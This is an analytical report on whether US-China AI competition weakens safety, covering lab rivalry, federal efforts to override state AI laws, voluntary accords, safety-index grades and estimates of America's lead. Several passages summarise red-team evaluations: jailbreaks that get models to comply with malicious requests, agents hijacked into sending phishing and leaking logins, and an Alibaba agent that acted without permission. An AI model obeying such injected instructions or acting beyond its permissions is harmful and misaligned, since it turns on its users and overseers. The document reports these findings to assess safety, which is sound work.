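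When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports another warning, that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. These warnings show that Anthropic considers caution a commercial disadvantage. They do not prove that it ever cut a test, because such filings list every conceivable danger, as a finance professor told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

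Company leaders use China to justify building powerful AI at all, but they mostly cite competition from one another when they explain why they cannot be more careful. In both of his essays on pacing, Amodei blames commercial competition for a race to the bottom on safety. He brings up authoritarian states when he explains why the industry should not stop altogether.

Commercial and national rivalry overlap, since a Chinese company can take customers from an American one, as DeepSeek threatened to do in 2025. Some of the pressure on OpenAI's testers may have come from commercial competition with Chinese companies. But no public document shows an American laboratory shortening a test because the United States would otherwise fall behind China.

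If OpenAI and Anthropic are rushing mainly because of each other, they would keep rushing even if the United States stopped trying to beat China. That would weaken critics' usual argument that the race undermines itself. Critics would have shown that racing makes American companies less careful, but not that racing China does.

Competition among American laboratories also weakens the case for an American lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over its nearest rival, wherever that rival is. Anthropic's promise to delay works the same way. If OpenAI were two weeks behind Anthropic, the promise would not apply, however far behind China was.

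## Has the aim of beating China held back government oversight?

American laboratories mostly cite competition with one another when they explain why they cannot be more careful. Since January 2025, however, the Trump administration has often cited the lead over China as a reason to avoid rules for AI companies, usually alongside other reasons. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, though several states have passed AI laws. If fear of China is stopping Congress, racing China makes American AI less safe, even if no laboratory thinks about China when it plans its tests.

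### A new federal policy

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can hardly have prompted a decision made the same day, so Sacks was using China to defend the revocation afterwards.

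The administration set out its wider policy in July 2025 in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (full title as given in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The plan's opening line about a race for global dominance mentions no rival, but its table of contents, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, includes the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

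The plan recommends removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws, but it also has sections on secure design and responding to AI incidents. Trump issued three orders with it, on faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI, and a rule that federal agencies buy only ideologically neutral language models (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025). The last order has little to do with China, so although winning a race was the plan's overall theme, the administration had other aims as well.

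### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November.

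In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and these later steps.

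The reason given in these phrases is the burden on companies, which someone could object to even if China had no AI industry. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small firms. Using the group's own assumptions, CCIA's economist estimates that overriding those rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Other campaigners added China to the argument. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

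The pressure seems to have worked in some states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

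Neither case shows that China was the deciding reason. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, is a Republican, and he beat a sitting senator in his party's primary four months after the White House letter. He plans to reintroduce the bill (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest example of the US government citing China as a reason to hold back oversight is from May 2026. Banks and other institutions had grown worried about the most powerful AI models, and the White House had prepared an order under which developers could let the government examine such models before release. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way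 of that lead".

The postponement may also have had a more mundane reason. Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, according to people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

Trump signed an order twelve days later. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials decide which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities in secret, so a model that was good at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking would not qualify.

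The order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It credits American leadership partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It mentions theft by adversaries but does not name China.

Concern about losing the lead to China therefore delayed a voluntary review by less than two weeks but did not stop it. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step. The same concern may have had a larger effect earlier by discouraging officials from drafting a mandatory version, but that is a guess.

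The government may have more control in practice than the order gives it. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, Washington was already slowing some releases despite its stated fear of China. But companies and the public would have no way of knowing which dangers it was checking for.

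### Answers to the calls for a slowdown

Trump rejected Amodei's September call for pacing, saying that America could not risk losing its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari reported. He was still making this argument in October, according to NDTV. China was his main stated reason for rejecting the call.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has used China in a different way. Earlier in the year he wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. This version of the safer-hands argument depends on America having a standard to offer, but the federal government has no binding safety standard for frontier models, and the administration is trying to override the states that have written their own.

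By November Bessent was talking more about shared danger. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed on a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. But Trump said at the same summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

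### The White House Accord

Trump did want something from the companies, since AI agents had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' systems. On September 29 he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
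- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

The companies that signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

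The companies also agreed to develop shared standards, which could become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington ignored safety to beat China. Trump accepted safety measures as long as they were voluntary and did not limit the companies' speed.

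### How much of the argument came from industry

Companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation years before Trump returned to office. Transformer's article gives several examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before AI models were released. The site warned that the bill, which never became law, would "let China take the lead on AI".

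OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The industry also has money and connections in government. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China win. Among Trump's AI advisers, Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

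This shows that companies repeated the argument and could reach the people making decisions, but not that their lobbying changed those decisions. Officials who came from the industry may have believed the argument before anyone lobbied them.

Chip policy offers better evidence. An administration that simply wanted to beat China would probably keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. But in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sacks's strategic defence was that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Still, the administration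 used the Chinese threat to resist rules that American companies disliked, and set it aside when an American company wanted to sell to China.

Lobbyists also lost several important fights. They could not save the ten-year ban in the Senate, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Transformer is not a neutral source either, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and supported research institutes whose former staff helped design Biden's chip controls. Anthropic has also cited the Chinese threat to argue for stricter chip controls. When companies cite the same threat to support opposite policies, their interests probably explain part of the difference.

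### Which rules bind anyone

By August 2026, ARI counted three states (California, New York and Illinois) with laws on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. California and New York also require developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Does it bind them? |
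|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | A safety framework, and in the first two states published test results | Yes, once in force |
| June 2026 executive order | To show the government models with strong hacking abilities before release | No |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | No |
| US–China alert channel | Nothing, since the governments alert each other | No |
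| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House | Incident reporting, audits and disclosure | Not unless it becomes law |

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A duty to publish test results lets outsiders see what a company knew, but it does not by itself stop the company from releasing a model that did badly.

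The alert channel is even harder to assess. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump's order against state AI laws binds federal agencies and costs some states money, but it cannot repeal those laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to do so.

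Congress could override state AI laws, and its plans for doing so have changed. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have suspended those laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the suspension. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred new state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

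Trahan made this change after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, but beating China will probably remain part of the debate. A new group of House members from both parties wants to reduce AI's dangers "without sacrificing American leadership", in the words of Lau and colleagues. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill.

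### Amodei's change of position

Amodei's views changed a good deal over the same period. In early 2025 he called the China argument against AI legislation correct, but he did not conclude that it ruled out all laws. He told ChinaTalk that the threat of legislation already made companies behave better. He considered the evidence of danger far too weak to persuade two rival powers to pause, but expected to learn much more within eighteen months.

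That June, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt" and asked for a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, he wanted mandatory tests for loss of control, automated AI research, and cyber and biological risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He said safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws and chip controls because policymakers were unwilling to go further.

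On November 30, 2026, the head of Anthropic published an outline for legislation that would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Under the outline, states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's earlier framework would have let a federal law replace state rules on the safety matters it covered.

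Such a law would force Anthropic's rivals to do things Anthropic has already begun doing, which gives Amodei a commercial reason to want it. It would also slow Anthropic more than the company has so far slowed itself. Others think Amodei does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so.

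Amodei still believes the premise of the China argument. He writes in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still relies on export controls to give American companies room to slow down. He wants to block China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres. He has changed his view of how much danger there is and how much law politicians will accept.

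## How large is the safety gap between American and Chinese developers, and is it shrinking?

The safer-hands argument depends on American developers being more careful than Chinese ones, and in the available comparisons the best American companies are. The comparisons differ much more on the size of the safety gap, and few of them repeat the same measurement later. Without repeated measurements, nobody can test the critics' prediction that racing shrinks the gap by making American companies less careful. The gap would also shrink if Chinese companies became more careful, but that would make everyone safer.

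### Refusing harmful requests

The most quoted figure comes from a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). In one test, it sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests and the American models with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

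CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to abandon the user's task and follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

CAISI is not a neutral tester. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But other testers have found the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the original R1 in early 2025, and the model blocked none of them.

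China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes a more informal test, in which DeepSeek's R1 gave its researchers accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave them detailed recipes. They used a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long ago blocked. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single such prompt. The article also says that DeepSeek's own technical papers report a jailbreaking rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this is good evidence that a gap exists, though a much smaller one than the nearly twelvefold gap CAISI measured.

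The measured gap depends heavily on how hard testers try to get around a model's safeguards. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But attackers with little skill got around its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. A comparison that used only direct requests might have found no gap between DeepSeek and the American companies.

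The evidence on other Chinese developers is thinner. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to the same four kinds of weapon far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic gives no rates, so this supports the claim that the Chinese model is less safe but doesn't show by how much.

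All these tests measure how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, not whether its developer could keep control of a system that acted against people's intentions.

Weak safeguards also do less damage on a less capable model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts that model about eight months behind the American frontier. The model solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It complies with an attacker's requests more readily than American models do, but it is less able to carry them out.

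### How open weights affect the comparison

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers, which makes a fair comparison hard. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights rather than through the vendor's service, so the 94% figure doesn't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. DeepSeek says it has such filters, but China Media Project's researchers still got dangerous answers on DeepSeek's website, where the filters were presumably on.

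DeepSeek's open weights may explain some of the gap between it and the American models, but one of those models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. NIST gives a single figure for all the American reference models, which doesn't show whether gpt-oss did worse than the others.

The refusal rate is a weak measure of an open-weight model's safety, because the developer cannot close an attacker's account or take back a downloaded copy. If DeepSeek trained its next model to refuse as reliably as GPT-5, the gap in CAISI's test would close, but a determined attacker could still remove the safeguards. The improved refusals would mainly protect against people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

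Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, objects to this way of judging safety. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that businesses can add the safety controls their work requires, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. That is a good answer when the user wants the model to be safe, but someone planning an attack will not add safety controls.

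The difference between the countries may be narrowing. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves. But China's new export controls on AI do not mean the end of open-weight models, according to an October 2026 briefing listed in *AI Safety in China* by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research firm.

### Publishing tests and preparing for loss of control

Companies also differ in how much they reveal about their testing. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A company can test without publishing, so the count measures openness and is only weak evidence of how careful the developers are.

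The broadest comparison of the two countries is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. The institute converts the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The table shows three of the six areas for the American and Chinese companies. "Risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous abilities, "current harms" covers safety benchmarks and the company's record of incidents, and "existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks, including loss of control.

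| Company | Country | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US | C+ | C | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | F | C- | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | C- | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | D- | F | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | 0.47 |

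The widest gap is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and all the other companies. xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai. On these grades, the safer-hands argument supports a lead for any of the top three, but not for American companies in general, since it would favor a lead for Z.ai over one for xAI.

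The gap is much wider in some areas than in others. In risk assessment, the three leaders average 2.3 and the three Chinese companies all score zero. In current harms, the leaders average 2.2 and the Chinese companies 1.4. This is partly because a company that publishes little about its tests gets an F for risk assessment, while outsiders can benchmark its models for current harms without its help. Reviewers also marked the leaders down for real-world harms, such as a user's suicide that, according to lawsuits, OpenAI's chatbot contributed to. An AI agent at Alibaba acted without permission, but reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

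The safer-hands argument depends most on preparation for loss of control, and no company scored above a D+ there. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy". They outscored the rest mainly on their safety research and their support for outside researchers. Several reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of losing control irreversibly. The American leaders are therefore somewhat better prepared than Chinese developers for loss of control, but they are also closer to building AI that could cause it.

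The index has weaknesses, most of which the institute acknowledges. It relies mainly on public information, which makes it hard to tell a careless company from a secretive one. The institute sent every company a questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

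Chinese companies may also score lower because they operate under a different system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) warned that it graded companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies rely less on their own rules because the government already regulates advanced AI. The 2026 reviewers knew this but still called it "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI to leave the whole problem to the government.

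Chinese tests also concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, according to China's state-backed research institute CAICT, as reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A Chinese developer could test its models thoroughly by the Chinese standard and still score badly on an American one. Its testing would be careful, but it would not be the kind that prevents a bioweapon or a loss of control.

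### Has the gap changed?

The Future of Life Institute has graded many of the same companies more than once, which makes its index the best available record of change.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
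| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The gap between the three leaders and the two Chinese companies hardly changed, from 1.67 points to 1.64, because both groups improved by about the same amount. If Meta and xAI are included, the gap fell from 1.26 to 1.11, entirely because Chinese scores rose. The American average stayed nearly the same because xAI's decline almost cancelled the other American companies' gains. The overall scores therefore show the erosion that critics predict only at xAI.

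These changes are too small to support strong conclusions. The institute used 33 indicators in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and only four reviewers served on both panels. The newer panel included Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Either could have changed the Chinese scores even if the companies did nothing differently.

The trend also depends on the starting date. Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose from an F to a D by December 2025, but by July 2026 Z.ai had slipped to a D- and DeepSeek had fallen back to an F. Over the same seven months, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades and OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C. Someone who compared only the last two editions would probably conclude that the gap was widening.

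American leaders have become less careful on some measures, most clearly in their commitments to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their safety policies to take account of what competitors do, and the 2026 reviewers found similar retreats elsewhere. One judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. The three Chinese companies in the index had no such commitments to weaken because they had never published a safety framework. The gap on this measure therefore shrank because American companies weakened their commitments.

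Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies' policies do not go that far, and OpenAI's still requires that overall risk not rise meaningfully.

A company can improve its safety grade by writing a more thorough policy that commits it to less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework. Anthropic then dropped its promise to pause, and in July 2026 it got a B-. Reviewers criticised the dropped promise but also thought Anthropic's framework the most detailed of any company's, which probably explains the better grade.

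Another case of erosion may be trials with human participants, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. In July 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with the only such trials on biological risks. A year later, its reviewers found that no company had run any on the flagship models chosen for the index. The companies might have run them on other models, so the finding could reflect the institute's choice of models.

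Transparency towards outsiders may have slipped as well. Stanford researchers ask companies to report on their own practices for a yearly ranking. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies engaged less than in 2024. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Nobody has published a second round of CAISI's refusal test, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. Nearly every attack on DeepSeek's models succeeded in tests from early 2025, September 2025 and 2026, but three different teams ran those tests with different methods. The results provide no evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards have become harder to break, and they cannot show whether the American figure of 8% has since changed.

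Other evidence suggests that progress varies by type of risk. The headline finding of Concordia AI's report on early 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change of method may account for some of the rise.

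The published data therefore cannot settle whether the gap is shrinking overall. American companies have weakened their safety promises, but their models' scores show little sign of a similar decline. None of the data measure the difference in the chance of disaster, which the break-even calculation needs.

### The race to the top

A shrinking safety gap can be good news, as in the earlier worked example where the leader shares its safety methods. Supporters of an American lead can therefore reply to critics that a leader's example prompts its rivals to become safer.

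Amodei calls this the race to the top, and gave his fullest account of it in November 2026. Besides competition for recruits, he names two ways a careful company can reduce the risk from everyone's AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. He insists that he does not mean rushing to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. His reason for being ahead therefore differs from the safer-hands argument, because the leader helps by being copied and does not have to finish first.

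There is decent evidence of copying among Western companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that a few companies began publishing written safety policies in September 2023, sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by the time METR compared them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025. Governments contributed to this spread, as well as competition. They organised the summit, and the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

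Whistleblowing policies, which protect staff who report dangers, spread from a lower-graded company to the top-graded one after bad publicity. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed its very restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The institute urged the other companies to match it. A year later Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, had published its own policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details of theirs.

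In the most recent example of a safety practice spreading between companies, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then matched the pledge. Amodei notes that the White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But bad practices can spread the same way. One reviewer observed that companies' safety frameworks tend not to require strict application when competitors don't do the same, which gives each company a reason to loosen its safeguards when others do.

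Amodei's mechanism should work less well between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so a Chinese laboratory cannot lose those customers to it, and few recruits are likely to be choosing between the two. Published research can still reach China, and some ideas have spread there. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments that strongly resembled international ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

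Chinese experts have created a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, see this as proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems. They add that the Chinese institute mainly represents China abroad and does not seem designed to test models at home. Chinese researchers do publish their own risk assessments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, proposes ways to protect models against attackers and loss of control, and describes AI safety as "a global public good".

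Chinese companies have been slow to keep the safety promises they sign. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so when the institute graded it in July 2026. Concordia AI's briefings since then are more encouraging. In the autumn of 2026, Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted what its Kimi models would do for hackers, and ByteDance set up a safety department. These steps came too late to affect the July grades. Z.ai's staged release resembles Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected partners. But China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control that September, so the companies may have been responding to Beijing.

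Amodei writes that his strategy, the race to the top, works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals learn what is possible from a leader's newest model and can copy or distil it. He believes that Anthropic's record over six years justifies the strategy, though he concedes many mistakes.

Whether he is right about China depends on which of the leader's achievements Chinese companies copy first. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. The first safety frameworks appeared in September 2023, and almost three years later none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published one. Chinese law covers some of what these frameworks do, so the safety lag is probably shorter than this suggests. It still looks longer than the capability lag, so an American company that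 speeds up is likely to advance Chinese models sooner than it improves Chinese precautions.

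## How much time does a lead buy, and would the leader use it for safety?

Even if speed makes the leader somewhat less careful, supporters of an American lead can reasonably reply that the leader could use its extra time for safety once its models become dangerous. In the break-even calculation, the leader's risk depends on how careful it is with the system that could cause a disaster, so rushing earlier, weaker models may do little harm if it lets the leader slow down later. This works only if the lead is long enough to matter and the leader is willing to give some of it up.

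### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates of the American lead compare test scores, measuring how long the best Chinese models take to match the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk.

Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, bringing the lead to nine months, though that is one writer's judgement. The added months may also be harder to use for more safety work, because a company that keeps a model in-house to test it is already using them for safety.

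The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the lead from computing power instead. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that America should be about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months agrees well with the test scores, but IFP had little evidence about distillation, so the close match may be partly luck.

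IFP's figures also imply, roughly, that each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, since sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a more generous estimate, that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years.

The rate at which computing power converts into lead time affects how realistic Anthropic's goal for 2028 is, a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the existing lead at "at least several months". It thinks the larger lead may be possible if America closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops large-scale distillation. It cites a study in which stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At Astral Codex Ten's rate, that advantage would give a lead of one to two years,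 the same as Anthropic's goal. At IFP's rate it would give only about 11 months, even if distillation stopped completely, and a 24-month lead would take more than 150 times China's computing power. The two ratios may not count the same chips, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the upper end of Anthropic's range is optimistic.

The average lead can also hide a smaller one in a skill that matters more than most. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where AI agents write and run software on their own. This may be the most worrying skill for safety, because AI research and building cyberattacks are both mostly software work, and it may also be where the United States has the least time to be careful.

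### The most that a lead can buy

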